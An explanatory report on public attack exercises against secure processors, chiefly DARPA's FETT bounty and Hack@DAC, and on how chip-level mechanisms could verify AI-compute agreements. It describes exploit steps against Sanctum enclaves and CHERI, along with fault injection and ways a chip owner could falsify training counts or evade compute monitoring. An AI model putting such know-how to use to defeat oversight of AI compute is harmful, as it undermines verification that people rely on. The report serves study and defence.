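# Bug bounties and hacking competitions against secure processors and hardware designs

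## Secure chips, AI verification and three kinds of public attack test

In public attack exercises on hardware, outsiders are invited to break the security of a computer chip or chip design under fixed rules, usually by a deadline. The best documented are the FETT bug bounty and the Hack@DAC competition. The US military research agency DARPA ran FETT in 2020 on experimental secure processors, whose circuits are meant to stop certain attacks even when the software running on them is flawed. Since 2018, teams in Hack@DAC have received chip designs with planted flaws.

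Bug bounties and hacking competitions for chips may be relevant to international agreements on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how one country might check another's large AI projects, partly through security features in the chips that run them. Those features would have to withstand attacks by the chips' owner, who might have access to government laboratories. How much a public contest reveals about their resistance to such attacks depends on which parts of a chip the contestants can reach, and therefore on the stage of the chip's life at which the contest is held.

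### From source code to silicon

Digital chips start as source code. Engineers describe the circuits at register-transfer level (RTL), which specifies what values the chip stores and how they change with each clock tick. Most large designs are systems-on-chip (SoCs), which combine processor cores, memory controllers, cryptographic units and other blocks on one chip. The designer buys some of these blocks from other firms. Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) warn in *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* that an access-control flaw in a single block can compromise the whole system.

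The designers then test the code. They can simulate it in software, which is slow, or load it onto an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that can imitate a processor design. The FPGA version runs at a fraction of the finished chip's speed, but it can start an operating system and run ordinary programs, so outsiders can attack the processor before it is manufactured. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated the cost overhead of emulating AI chips at around 10,000 times, which makes it practical only on a very small scale. A security block within such a chip is much easier to emulate because it can be far smaller. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a design that checks digital signatures with about 9,000 logic gates.

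Once the team is satisfied with the RTL, software converts it into a network of gates and then into a physical layout, which a factory builds on silicon in as many as 100 layers. Mistakes are expensive to fix after that, because a flaw in the circuits is in every copy of the chip and can't be patched like a flaw in software. Paria and colleagues list the remaining options as complex workarounds, restrictions in the chip's low-level software, or a new design. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion. Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone.

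Ordinary testing does not reliably catch such flaws in time. Engineers mostly check that a chip does what its specification requires, and seldom check whether it also permits something nobody intended.

### How a chip could report its own training

Suppose two states agree not to train any AI model with more than a set amount of computation. US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a similar threshold by requiring developers to report any AI system whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). Under the states' agreement, every AI chip also has to report how many operations it has performed. A counter in the chip's circuits keeps the tally, and the chip's owner may have good reason to want a lower number.

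Firmware, the low-level software that runs beneath the operating system and controls the hardware, reads the counter. An owner who could replace the firmware could make the chip report any number. Secure boot guards against this. Each time the chip powers up, code fixed permanently in the chip checks a cryptographic signature on the firmware and starts it only if an approved party signed it. Making such a signature requires a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Some chips add rollback protection, a stored minimum version number that stops the owner from reinstalling an older, properly signed version with a known security flaw.

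The root of trust is the small part of a chip that holds the keys and checks everything else. If it fails, the chip's other protections fail too. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out that anyone who extracts the private key from a chip that reports its location can fake that location. An owner with a copy of the key could also fake a training count by signing false reports on a laptop while the chip did something else.

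The owner also controls the operating system, so the program that turns the counter's reading into a report needs protection from the operating system. The program can run in an enclave, a region of memory and execution that the hardware isolates even from the operating system. Chip companies offer a version called Confidential Computing. An inspector's test can also run in an enclave on the owner's secret model, without either party seeing the other's material.

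Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about what it is and what software it runs. If the chip's owner reports only a figure, such as 3 × 10²¹ operations, an inspector has no evidence that it is true. Attestation shows the inspector that a genuine chip produced the figure while running approved firmware and the agreed counting program. The inspector can also send a fresh random number for the chip to include in the signed statement, which prevents the owner from resubmitting an old report.

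### What verification asks of the hardware

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification that one state, the Verifier, can use to inspect another, the Prover. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work. Two more are network taps and analog sensors, such as power meters, which sit outside the AI chips. The sixth, on-chip verification, relies on features that the manufacturer builds into the chips. It offers the closest view of what they compute.

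In the on-chip scheme, the chips sign workload certificates. A certificate might state that a given model came from particular code and data, or that a given output came from a particular model. The scheme requires secure boot that is at least tamper-evident, meaning that nobody can disable it without leaving traces, even by using a chip's own option to switch it off.

Even if certificates are accurate, a state could delete those that reveal what it wants to hide. Baker and colleagues suggest several safeguards. The chip could store a count of its certificates where the owner cannot alter it. Each certificate could record the chip-hours it accounts for, so that the Verifier can compare the total with the chip-hours available from all known chips. Or the chip could limit its own functions until it receives confirmation that the certificate arrived. A Prover might also connect altered chips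 to a cluster of compliant ones. To prevent this, the chips would have to check each other's credentials.

Baker and colleagues rate the security of current hardware as poor. Individual researchers with small budgets have bypassed the security features of leading companies' chips. The Verifier may not trust the designer or the factory, and companies face commercial pressure to put speed before security. Hardware-security academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely have leading outside laboratories stress-test their products. They expect on-chip mechanisms to have irreparable flaws unless there is a major effort to prevent them, though they acknowledge that existing mechanisms may turn out to be secure enough.

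*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes flexHEG, a design in which a separate guarantee processor does the checking. This processor sits between the AI chip and the rest of the world and can read the data and instructions passing in and out. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. If someone tries to open it, a detection system wipes the secrets inside, including the key for signing claims, and can also blow microscopic fuses that leave the AI chip useless. The design would be fully open source so that every party could audit it, and it would have to resist tampering even by states. An owner could then prove that training a model took fewer than a given number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps of AI, without disclosing the exact number.

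The boundary between on-chip and off-chip is not clear-cut here. Baker and colleagues group flexHEGs with network taps. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Petrie and Aarne consider putting the guarantee processor on the AI chip, on its circuit board or in a replaceable network card.

Petrie and Aarne also work through the training count for a whole cluster, where simple addition goes wrong. Say chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it arrives at 5,000, although the true total is 3,000. Their remedy is a log with a separate entry for each chip:

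- At power-up, each guarantee processor takes a new identity number and sets its count to zero.
- Whenever its chip sends data to another, the full log travels in front of the data.
- The receiving processor copies any entry it lacks. For chips already in its log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

A log for a million sources takes about 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes that AI chips routinely exchange. The owner could still bring back work from an earlier training run disguised as fresh data. To prevent this, the processor would record a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of everything that enters from outside, and auditors would match the hashes against data they had inspected.

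Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for checking what a chip has done. If the hardware must also guarantee future behaviour, the enclosure needs to disable the chip when someone tampers with it, because a state might openly break the agreement and remove the mechanism. They think states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. Their standard is that most actors should lose more by cheating than they gain.

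### Progress by late 2026

The full flexHEG design remains a proposal. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum essay, reports a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024 but says flexHEGs are not yet ready for deployment. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but their own rough estimate for features inside the chip or its circuit board was 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work to when the new chips displace the old ones in frontier AI development. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that older chips would meanwhile keep running with limited guarantees or none. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* names two open-source designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, as possible bases for the guarantee processor.

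Location checks are further along. US policymakers increasingly see them as a way to detect chip smuggling, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). In December, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Nvidia now requires cloud operators outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence verification tool and plans on-site inspections. Knowing a chip's location does not reveal what it computes.

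Other efforts are at an earlier stage. The company OPAQUE has an open standard for locking an AI model's weights to approved hardware, but Pogorelec (2026) noted in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence in place of real chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a cluster's traffic from outside. It favours FPGAs for security, partly because a saboteur in the supply chain cannot know in advance what circuit an FPGA will hold. In November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by a group of Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), still described the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing further research and testing.

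### Where an attacker could strike

An owner who wanted to falsify the training count could go for any of five layers:

- Design logic: a mistake in the RTL might let ordinary software overwrite the counter, or leave a debugging port open to anyone who connects to it.
- Firmware: a programming error such as a buffer overflow, in which excess input spills into neighbouring memory, can give the attacker control. The counting rules may also have a gap through which a forbidden workload passes as a permitted one.
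- Operating system interface: the owner can send the chip any command the interface accepts, in any order. General-purpose systems are also hard to secure. Linux has millions of lines of code, and Baker and colleagues would prefer a stripped-down system for verification.
- Physical package: fault injection means disturbing a chip's power, clock, light or electromagnetic surroundings so that it makes a useful error. In a common version that Petrie and Aarne describe, the attacker installs altered firmware and disturbs the voltage at the exact moment when secure boot checks the signature, so that the check wrongly passes. Side channels leak secrets through timing, power use or other physical traces.
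- Manufacture: someone at the design firm or the factory could add a back door. To find it, inspectors would take random samples apart layer by layer and compare them with the declared design. They would also have to confirm that a published root of trust really connects to the rest of the chip and is no decoy.

Testing a chip alone would not reveal attacks that bypass it. Petrie and Aarne mention two: stealing the keys that authorise flexHEG devices, and secretly connecting clusters that are supposed to be separate.

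### Three ways to let outsiders try

A bug bounty pays outsiders for each valid vulnerability they report. In a bounty on a prototype, the organisers load an unfinished processor design onto FPGAs and give participants access to the running system. For a secure processor, they may deliberately leave known vulnerabilities in the software, because the designers claim the hardware will stop attacks that exploit them.

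In planted-bug competitions, the organisers insert known flaws into a design. Teams receive the RTL, the specification and a threat model, which states what an attacker can do and what the chip must protect. They look for the flaws by reading the code and simulating it. They also use formal verification, a mathematical check that a design satisfies a stated property in every case the model covers, and fuzzing, which feeds the design many generated inputs and watches for wrong behaviour. The organisers can count the planted flaws that teams missed, which is impossible in a bounty because nobody knows how many flaws the prototype contained.

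A finished-chip challenge offers a public reward for breaking a manufactured chip. Contestants usually have physical access to the chip, so they can probe it or disturb its power supply. Paria and colleagues note that participants in contests on closed devices may prove that a device is vulnerable but still be unable to identify the design error responsible.

| | Bounty on a prototype | Planted-bug competition | Finished-chip challenge |
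|---|---|---|---|
| Design logic | Exposed through the running system | Exposed directly, in the source code | Exposed only through the chip's behaviour |
| Firmware | Exposed if the rules include it | Exposed where organisers supply it with the design | Exposed |
| Operating system interface | Exposed | Mostly out of reach, since teams work largely in simulation | Exposed if the chip runs such software |
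| Physical package | Out of reach, since an FPGA stands in for the chip | Out of reach | Exposed |
| Manufacture | Out of reach | Out of reach | Present in the samples, but rarely the target |
| What attackers may see | A running system and its documentation, sometimes source code | RTL, specifications and security objectives | The chip, its ports and its physical signals; often little of the internal design |
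| What counts as success | A repeatable attack that defeats a protection the designers claim | A located flaw with evidence, such as a failed formal check or a working exploit | An extracted secret or another demonstrated break |

None of these formats normally involves comparing a manufactured chip with its published design, so a back door added at the factory could go undetected in all of them.

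## What hackers broke in DARPA's FETT bounty on secure processors

DARPA's Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT) bounty targeted prototypes from System Security Integration Through Hardware and Firmware (SSITH), a research programme DARPA launched in 2017. Software security has long depended on patching flaws one at a time, after which attackers move on to the next. SSITH aimed to build secure processors that would make whole classes of these flaws useless to an attacker.

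SSITH took its seven classes of vulnerability from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue that the MITRE Corporation maintains. DARPA's *Hardware Vulnerabilities* presents them as comic-book villains. In plainer terms they are:

- Buffer errors: a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for a piece of data.
- Code injection: the attacker gets the machine to run instructions that the attacker supplied.
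- Permissions, privileges and access control: someone receives rights they should not have.
- Resource management: a program misuses memory, processor time or communications, for example by using a block of memory after giving it up.
- Information leakage: secrets escape through careless data transfers, caches or error messages.
- Numeric errors: a calculation or conversion goes wrong, for example because the result is too large for the space reserved for it.
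- Cryptographic errors: a flaw in the use or execution of cryptography exposes data or lets an intruder in.

In every class, SSITH dealt only with attacks that come in through software. Physical tampering with the chip was outside its aims.

### How the bounty worked

In June 2020 DARPA (2020) announced FETT, its first bug bounty, with the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service and Synack, a company that organises security testing by a pool of vetted freelancers. Newcomers could qualify for a faster route into the pool through an open hacking contest. DARPA (2020) reported that 24 of the more than 500 people who registered had qualified by the time the bounty opened in July.

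Each research team built its prototype by adding its own protections to a processor core that used RISC-V, an open set of basic processor instructions. Galois, a computer science research firm, built the system that ran the designs on FPGAs in Amazon's cloud. To attack a design, a participant started a cloud machine that imitated it, according to *Morpheus II* by Harris, Verma and colleagues. The machine came with an operating system and a demonstration application, such as a voter registration system filled with invented voters.

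The organisers had left known vulnerabilities in this software, and a participant who could still exploit one on a SSITH processor earned a reward. Each team also wrote a list of missions, from easy to hard, and released the tools for building software for its processor.

DARPA also let participants win by writing their own vulnerable program and showing that an attacker could exploit it despite the processor's claimed protections. This was a harder test for the designers, because a participant could first look for a gap in the protections and then write a program with a flaw they didn't cover.

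DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty* invited participants to attack "the software layer". The FPGAs were in Amazon's data centres and all access was remote, which ruled out physical attacks.

### Four ways to make a processor harder to attack

**CHERI**, from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, changes how programs refer to memory. Programs find their data through pointers, which are numbers that hold memory addresses. An ordinary pointer doesn't record how much memory the program may access from that address. CHERI replaces it with a capability, which holds the address, a lower bound, an upper bound and a set of permissions.

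Suppose a program sets aside 16 bytes starting at address 1000, and an attacker sends 20 bytes of input. An ordinary processor writes the last four bytes into the memory that follows, but a CHERI processor checks each write against the bounds and stops the program when it tries to write to address 1016, which is outside them.

To stop attackers from forging capabilities with wider bounds, the hardware keeps a validity bit for each capability in a separate place that programs cannot write to directly. Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues (2026), in *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux*, explain that reading ordinary data as a capability gives an invalid one. Programs can therefore only derive new capabilities from those they already have. CHERI also supports compartments, which divide a large program into parts that each hold only the capabilities they need.

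**Morpheus**, from the University of Michigan, leaves the bugs in place and hides the information an attacker needs to exploit them. In a common attack, the attacker uses excess input to overwrite a return address, the stored pointer to where the processor continues when a function ends, with the address of code they want to run. Morpheus keeps such pointers encrypted and decrypts them only when the processor jumps to them. If an attacker writes in a plain address, Morpheus decrypts it into a meaningless one, and the program usually crashes.

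The original Morpheus design also changed its encryption keys while programs were running, about 20 times a second. Harris and colleagues built a simpler version for the bounty, called Morpheus II, which encrypts program code and pointers to code but leaves pointers to data unprotected. Its keys change only when the machine starts, restarts or detects a violation, such as an attempt to access forbidden memory. The team simplified the design because the original needed two extra tag bits for each word of memory and a complicated compiler, and they wanted something they could build quickly with little loss of speed.

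**HARD**, from Lockheed Martin, adds a security co-processor that monitors the instructions running on the main processor, infers from their pattern what the program is doing, and flags anything that resembles an attack. The main processor needs little change, but HARD has to recognise an attack in progress, whereas a CHERI bounds check works without recognising attacks.

**Sanctum**, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), isolates sensitive programs in enclaves. A small piece of privileged firmware, the Security Monitor, sets up the enclaves and controls what may run in them. Of the four designs, Sanctum is the closest to what on-chip verification would require, because on-chip verification would also rely on enclaves.

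Five targets were open at the launch:

| Design | Processor | Operating system | Demonstration software |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHERI | 64-bit | FreeBSD | Voter registration database |
| Morpheus II | 32-bit | FreeRTOS | Medical database of invented COVID-19 patients |
| HARD | 32-bit | FreeRTOS | Client for over-the-air software updates |
| HARD | 64-bit | Debian Linux | Voter registration database |
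| Sanctum | 64-bit | Linux | Enclaves protecting encryption keys and a password manager |

### The official results

According to DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021), more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on the targets and found 10 valid vulnerabilities. Seven were critical and three were high on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard severity scale.

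Most of the critical vulnerabilities came from interactions between the new hardware, its firmware and the operating system. DARPA concluded from this that design and verification methods need to cover all three together. Even thoroughly checked circuits can be vulnerable if the firmware gives them the wrong instructions.

Keith Rebello, who managed the programme, noted that most of the bug reports came from the second challenge, in which participants wrote their own vulnerable programs. He took the results as evidence that the hardware was effective against common attacks. That conclusion is fair for a voting or hospital system, where an outsider has to work with the software the operator runs. The owner of an AI chip chooses the software, and so is more like the participants in the second challenge.

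DARPA's announcement did not list the ten vulnerabilities by design. Harris and colleagues state that none affected Morpheus II, which leaves CHERI, HARD and Sanctum as the designs where they could have been found.

### Why the published figures differ

Accounts of FETT give conflicting numbers, mainly because some count the whole programme and others a single target.

The figure of 580 researchers covers all the targets, and DARPA's programme page rounds it up to nearly 600. Harris and colleagues count 535 who tried to break Morpheus II. University of Michigan's *Shape-shifting computer chip thwarts an army of hackers* gives 525 for the same processor, and neither account explains the small difference. IEEE Spectrum's *Morpheus Turns a CPU Into a Rubik's Cube to Defeat Hackers* makes a more serious error by crediting Morpheus alone with resisting all 580 researchers and all 13,000 hours.

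DARPA opened five targets and planned to add three, but Harris and colleagues count seven in all, including their own. Probably only two of the three additions opened, unless the two sources counted variants of a design differently.

DARPA's results list four vulnerabilities that the teams patched during the bounty and the researchers then retested, but the programme page mentions three fixes. Both counts could be right if one fix closed two vulnerabilities.

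DARPA planned to run the bounty from July to September 2020 and later reported that it had run from July to October. The bounty opened on 15 July, so a three-month run would have ended in mid-October. The University of Michigan's *DARPA pitted 500+ hackers against this computer chip. The chip won* gives the dates as June through August, but only the qualifying contest was under way in June.

DARPA also reported that researchers tested "more than 980 SSITH processors". This number most likely counts the emulated processors that participants started, since they started cloud machines as they needed them. That would be fewer than two per researcher on average. There were far fewer than 980 designs, and no SSITH chips had been manufactured.

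### Two ways into Sanctum's enclaves

The most detailed public account of the attacks is Synack's *How I hacked my way to the top*, by the top-ranked researcher, who had taken apart Blu-ray players in college and joined Synack's pool through the June contest. The researcher found four vulnerabilities in Sanctum and two in CHERI. These would be six of the ten if DARPA counted them the same way.

Sanctum's Security Monitor accepts requests only from the kernel, the core of the operating system. The researcher therefore wrote a kernel module, which is code that the kernel loads into itself, to send requests to the monitor. This was within the rules because Sanctum was supposed to withstand a hostile operating system.

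To set up an enclave, the Security Monitor locks a region of memory, decrypts and loads the program, and fixes the point where it starts to run. A cryptographic signature covers the whole sequence, so if anyone adds or changes a step, the signature does not match and the enclave does not start.

MIT had published the source code, and the researcher read it with a particular question in mind: would the safeguards still work if two enclaves existed at once? They did not. A thread is a sequence of instructions that a processor carries out, and each enclave has its own. Nothing in the Security Monitor stopped a thread that belonged to one enclave from running inside another. The attack went as follows:

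1. The researcher placed the attack code in ordinary shared memory.
2. They set up a first enclave in the normal way, with a valid signature.
3. They set up a minimal second enclave and gave the address of the attack code as its thread's starting point.
4. They ran the second enclave's thread inside the first enclave.

The attacker's thread copied out the first enclave's decrypted memory. The circuits blocked outside access to that memory, but the firmware failed because its Security Monitor had let the thread in. The first enclave's signature remained valid, so checking it would not have revealed the attack. An AI chip's signing key would have been just as exposed in such an enclave.

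The second published attack exploited an integer overflow. Sanctum's enclaves can send each other messages through virtual mailboxes. Whoever creates an enclave chooses how many mailboxes it has, and the Security Monitor calculates how much memory they need. The researcher asked for about a quintillion (10¹⁸) mailboxes. The memory required exceeded the largest 64-bit number (2⁶⁴ − 1, or about 18 quintillion), so the calculation started again from zero and gave a small number. This created a tiny enclave with an enormous range of valid mailbox numbers, most of which pointed to memory that belonged to something else.

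A message to one of those mailboxes should have overwritten memory almost anywhere in the system, but when the researcher tried to overwrite another enclave's signature, the machine crashed. A second bug in the Security Monitor replaced the message with some of the firmware's internal data, so the attacker could choose where to write but not what.

After hours of work, the researcher found a place where the wrong data would still work. Overwriting part of the memory used to calculate a signature could reset an enclave's thread count to zero. This required several values at the destination to be correct. The last step of creating an enclave set two of them, leaving a single byte, so the researcher tried all 256 possible values. They then deleted the enclaves, but the attack thread remained. By running it in a new enclave, they could again execute any code and read the decrypted contents.

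The firmware failed here too, through one of the seven kinds of weakness that SSITH had set out to defend against. Sanctum's enclaves depend on the Security Monitor, which had no protection against errors in its own arithmetic. IEEE Spectrum's *Darpa Hacks Its Secure Hardware, Fends Off Most Attacks* cites another example from Rebello, in which a participant stole the password manager from its enclave by hacking the firmware that monitors security. This may be one of the same researcher's attacks.

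### Two ways round CHERI's bounds

CHERI was a larger target because its protections involve the processor, the compiler (which turns source code into machine instructions) and the operating system. All the source code was public. The researcher studied the processor definition and the compiler without much success, so they turned to the software that hands out capabilities. One person's reading is weak evidence that the circuits were sound.

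C programs request memory through a function called *malloc*. On CHERI, *malloc* returns a capability whose bounds match the size of the request. It must also ensure that the memory contains no old capabilities, because the program could use any it found. The researcher saw that *malloc* did this correctly.

A related function, *realloc*, resizes an existing block of memory. To enlarge a block, it takes over the neighbouring one if that is free. The CHERI version erased the neighbour's contents first but missed the initial 64 bytes, where the memory allocator kept its records. Those records included capabilities for a very large region of memory.

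To exploit this, the researcher wrote a program that requested two neighbouring blocks of memory, freed the second and enlarged the first into its space. The enlarged block now contained the allocator's powerful capabilities. The program then let a user choose a position in the block and write data through the pointer stored there, so a user who chose a leaked capability could overwrite other blocks.

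This was the first successful attack on CHERI in the bounty, and it exploited a flaw in the system software. The processor correctly enforced the bounds of a capability that the program should never have received. The researcher calls the example contrived because it needs a program that trusts whatever it finds in newly acquired memory. An attacker would have to find such a program already running, unless they could install their own software.

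In the final week, the researcher found a second flaw, this one in the operating system. A program can ask the kernel to read or write data in the background by passing it a buffer (a block of memory for the data) and a length. The kernel function that handled these requests didn't check whether the buffer came with a valid capability, so a program could give a length that exceeded the buffer's bounds and the kernel would write past the end.

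The same function also served pipes, which pass output from one program to another program or a file, and a tool for intercepting network traffic. The researcher built a working demonstration for each of the three. The hardware could have stopped the overflow, but the operating system's kernel never gave it the right bounds to check.

None of the four published attacks relied on an error in the processor's circuits, so the flaws they exploited were much easier to fix. MIT and the CHERI team responded quickly, in many cases sending the researcher patches to test. DARPA's description of the critical vulnerabilities covers only a majority of them, so some of the others may have been flaws in the circuits.

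### The processor nobody broke

Morpheus II was the second most attacked target, but no attack on it succeeded during the three months. According to *Morpheus II* (Austin, Harris and colleagues, 2021), the organisers added a "high-value payout" towards the end for anyone who could run code on the machine through its database software, but nobody collected it.

The University of Michigan headlined its article "The chip won" and called the chip "unhackable", with the quotation marks in the original. Todd Austin, who led the team, described Morpheus as "perhaps the closest thing to a future-proof secure system". Earlier coverage was more careful. Naked Security's *Shapeshifting Morpheus chip aims to baffle hackers* reported that the engineers were reluctant to use the word "unhackable", and pointed out that Morpheus does not address every type of attack.

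The university's article also described a processor that reshuffles its code and data 20 times a second, as DARPA had at the launch. The original design did this, but Morpheus II changed its keys only on a restart or a violation, so the bounty did not test the feature emphasised in the publicity.

The attackers also had different access. On Sanctum and CHERI, the leading researcher ran their own code on the machine, but on Morpheus II, participants had to break into the medical database by sending requests to its web server. They had the vulnerable software's source code and the tools to build similar programs, but they did not have the exact program running on the target and could not attach a debugger. The bounty's terms barred the designers from speaking to the attackers, so Harris and colleagues could only suppose that encryption had stopped the attackers, and do not know how many came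 close or gave up early.

Their own tests show more about the limits of Morpheus II. They wrote six small attacks from different vulnerability classes, and Morpheus II stopped four. Of the two that succeeded, one recovered a stored password and the other obtained a pointer to data from an error message. Both exploited data that Morpheus II leaves unencrypted. An attacker who wanted to change a training count would also target data, and might not need to hijack the program's flow.

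Harris and colleagues also estimated how long a patient attacker would need. Some attacks work by guesswork: the attacker sends an address, sees whether the program crashes, waits for it to restart and tries again until they find a useful fragment of code. On the prototype each failed guess cost 14.89 seconds, most of it for the restart. Without the Morpheus protections, finding one fragment took about 57,500 guesses:

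57,500 × 14.89 seconds ≈ 10 days

With the protections, the attacker has to guess an encrypted 32-bit address, and each restart brings a new key, so nothing learned from earlier failures helps:

2³² × 14.89 seconds ≈ 2,000 years

Part of that margin exists because the prototype ran at only 50 megahertz. If a faster chip cut each attempt to one second, the second figure would fall to about 136 years, but the ratio between the two figures would stay at roughly 75,000 to one. The estimate also assumes that the attacker has no better method than guessing. Harris and colleagues excluded fault injection, interference with the boot sequence and tampering with the random number generator from their threat model, though a chip's owner could try all three.

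Other researchers have criticised the original Morpheus mainly for the extra hardware it needs and for its limits against local attackers. *Using Name Confusion to Enhance Security* (2019) accepts that changing keys every few milliseconds is enough against an attacker across a network, but argues that faster changes would help against a local attacker who can exploit side channels. *LIPPEN* (2026) objects to the extra memory tags and specialised circuits. Both papers propose rival designs, and neither reports breaking Morpheus. Morpheus II avoids the tags but leaves data pointers exposed.

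Morpheus left the SSITH programme after the bounty. Austin and a colleague founded Agita Labs to develop it further, and by 2021 technology derived from it was running in Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds.

### From emulated processors to silicon

FETT tested designs on FPGAs, but DARPA wanted them made into chips. In 2020 Rebello hoped the programme's chips could be on the market within two to four years, according to CyberScoop's *DARPA invites hackers to break hardware to make it more secure*. After the bounty, the teams were to fix the remaining vulnerabilities, build a system-on-chip in silicon and adapt their protections to the more common Arm and x86 processors. By early 2021 three teams had moved their designs to Arm, in much less time than the first versions had taken.

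In October 2021 DARPA (2021) announced the programme's final stage. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA shares SSITH program progress* reported that Lockheed Martin planned a custom chip with a dual-core Arm processor. Manufacturing the chip would have allowed the physical tests that FETT had to leave out.

In June 2021, DARPA made the test platform public (DARPA, 2021). The release included the software that manages the emulated systems, the tools for measuring security and performance, the basic RISC-V processors without the SSITH protections, and a simplified model of a car's electronics for trying out attacks on steering and brakes. The platform came out of Galois' *BESSPIN* project, which aimed to develop measures of how well a processor's protections work. In *DARPA bug bounty helped strengthen research agency's security defenses*, Rebello told The Daily Swig that others could reuse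 the platform for future processors. A group developing a small security processor for AI chips could start from it instead of building a remote testing system from scratch.

### CHERI after the bounty

Of the four designs, CHERI has the longest public record since 2020. The chip designer Arm used British government funding to put it into Morello, an experimental board with four CHERI-enabled processor cores. Microsoft developed a smaller version, CHERIoT, for simple embedded devices. Design & Reuse's *lowRISC and SCI Semiconductor Partner to Create First CHERIoT Commercial Tapeout* describes plans for a commercial CHERIoT chip. lowRISC also hosts OpenTitan, which could serve as the basis for flexHEG's guarantee processor.

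The largest evaluation since FETT was mainly about how usable CHERI is. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025) analysed reports from 15 teams that spent up to 12 months moving defence-related software to Morello boards. The changes were often small. One library of about 217,000 lines needed only 39 lines changed, plus ten new lines for the build tools. But the teams struggled with outdated documentation, missing tools and an unstable operating system, and one popular networking framework at times lost 35% of its throughput.

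The exercise was much longer than FETT, but it was not a comparable test of CHERI's defences, because no team explicitly set out to make its product secure and most tested only whether the software still worked. Faily still identified several ways in which bad configuration could make a system easier to attack. For example, the default compiler settings gave up some protection for compatibility, and programs could keep valid capabilities for memory they had already freed. Faily also disputes the broader claims for CHERI, finding that by default it appears to address only two of the ten most dangerous software weaknesses in the MITRE catalogue.

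There is also evidence that CHERI works against real bugs. In 2026 a language model helped find a flaw in the FreeBSD kernel that could give a remote attacker control of the machine. Davis (2026), in *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD*, reports that a Cambridge researcher tried the first step of the attack on CheriBSD, the CHERI version of the same system. The processor detected the overflow and stopped the kernel before the overflow corrupted any memory. The attacker could still crash the machine, but could not take it over this way. Davis works for a company that develops CHERI, though the test was simple, since both systems contained the same vulnerable code.

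The weak points that FETT exposed in CHERI's system software have been more persistent. Three years after the *realloc* leak, Bramley, Jacob and colleagues (*Picking a CHERI Allocator*, 2023) attacked several memory allocators on a Morello board. CheriBSD's default allocator and all but one of the others were vulnerable to at least some of the attacks. The blogger roundofthree tested CHERI with flaws planted in the nginx web server for another DARPA competition, and found that errors involving freed memory needed case-by-case analysis.

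Guzairov and colleagues attacked CHERI's compartments in 2026. They assumed that the hardware works perfectly and that a program contains a malicious library confined to its own compartment. The library starts with any capability it can obtain, searches the memory that capability covers, collects every valid capability it finds there, and then searches the memory those cover.

On both CheriBSD and a version of Linux for Morello, the library could use a routine request to load another library to gain access to capabilities for the main program and everything that program had loaded. It could also collect capabilities that other functions had failed to erase from memory, much as the *realloc* attack had done in 2020. In the final demonstration, it stole a private key from the main program. Guzairov and colleagues propose software fixes, but a verification system would have to get every such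 detail right before an inspector could rely on the compartments.

FETT excluded physical attacks, and they remain outside CHERI's threat model. In *CHERI under Fault Injection*, Schreyer (2026) used a software emulator to simulate such attacks. Schreyer flipped chosen bits in capabilities, which can widen their bounds or make an invalid one valid again, and made the processor skip the check before a write. One or two faults were enough for each of four kinds of attack, including a buffer overflow and a takeover of the program's control flow. These counts are minimums, because the emulator placed and timed every fault exactly, while an attacker with real equipment would probably need many attempts. Schreyer also notes that CHERI still made attacks harder, because the same software flaws could be exploited on an unprotected processor without any faults.

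## Which planted bugs teams find and miss at Hack@DAC

The organisers of Hack@DAC can count the planted flaws that teams miss, whereas DARPA could not know how many vulnerabilities the FETT participants missed.

The finalists compete at the Design Automation Conference (DAC), an annual event for the chip-design industry. Intel set up the contest in 2018 with Texas A&M University and the Technical University of Darmstadt. Two of the organisers, Kanuparthi and Khattri (2025), explain in *Raising Awareness of Hardware Security Weaknesses* that outside researchers concentrated on deliberate sabotage of chips and gave little attention to accidental flaws. They also had few examples to learn from, because companies did not publish the flawed code behind known vulnerabilities.

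### How the organisers prepare a flawed chip

Each edition starts from an open-source design for a complete system-on-chip. The design has to be stable, run in a simulator and fit on an FPGA. The organisers have mainly used four:

- PULPino, a simple microcontroller with one RISC-V core.
- PULPissimo, a similar chip with room for extra processing units and with direct memory access, which lets other blocks use the memory without going through the core.
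- OpenPiton, a Princeton University design that the organisers set up with two cores running at different privilege levels.
- OpenTitan Earl Grey, a root of trust.

Kanuparthi and Khattri say the OpenTitan contests began in 2021, but one of their examples comes from an altered version of OpenPiton from the same year. There was more than one contest that year, so the organisers may have used both designs.

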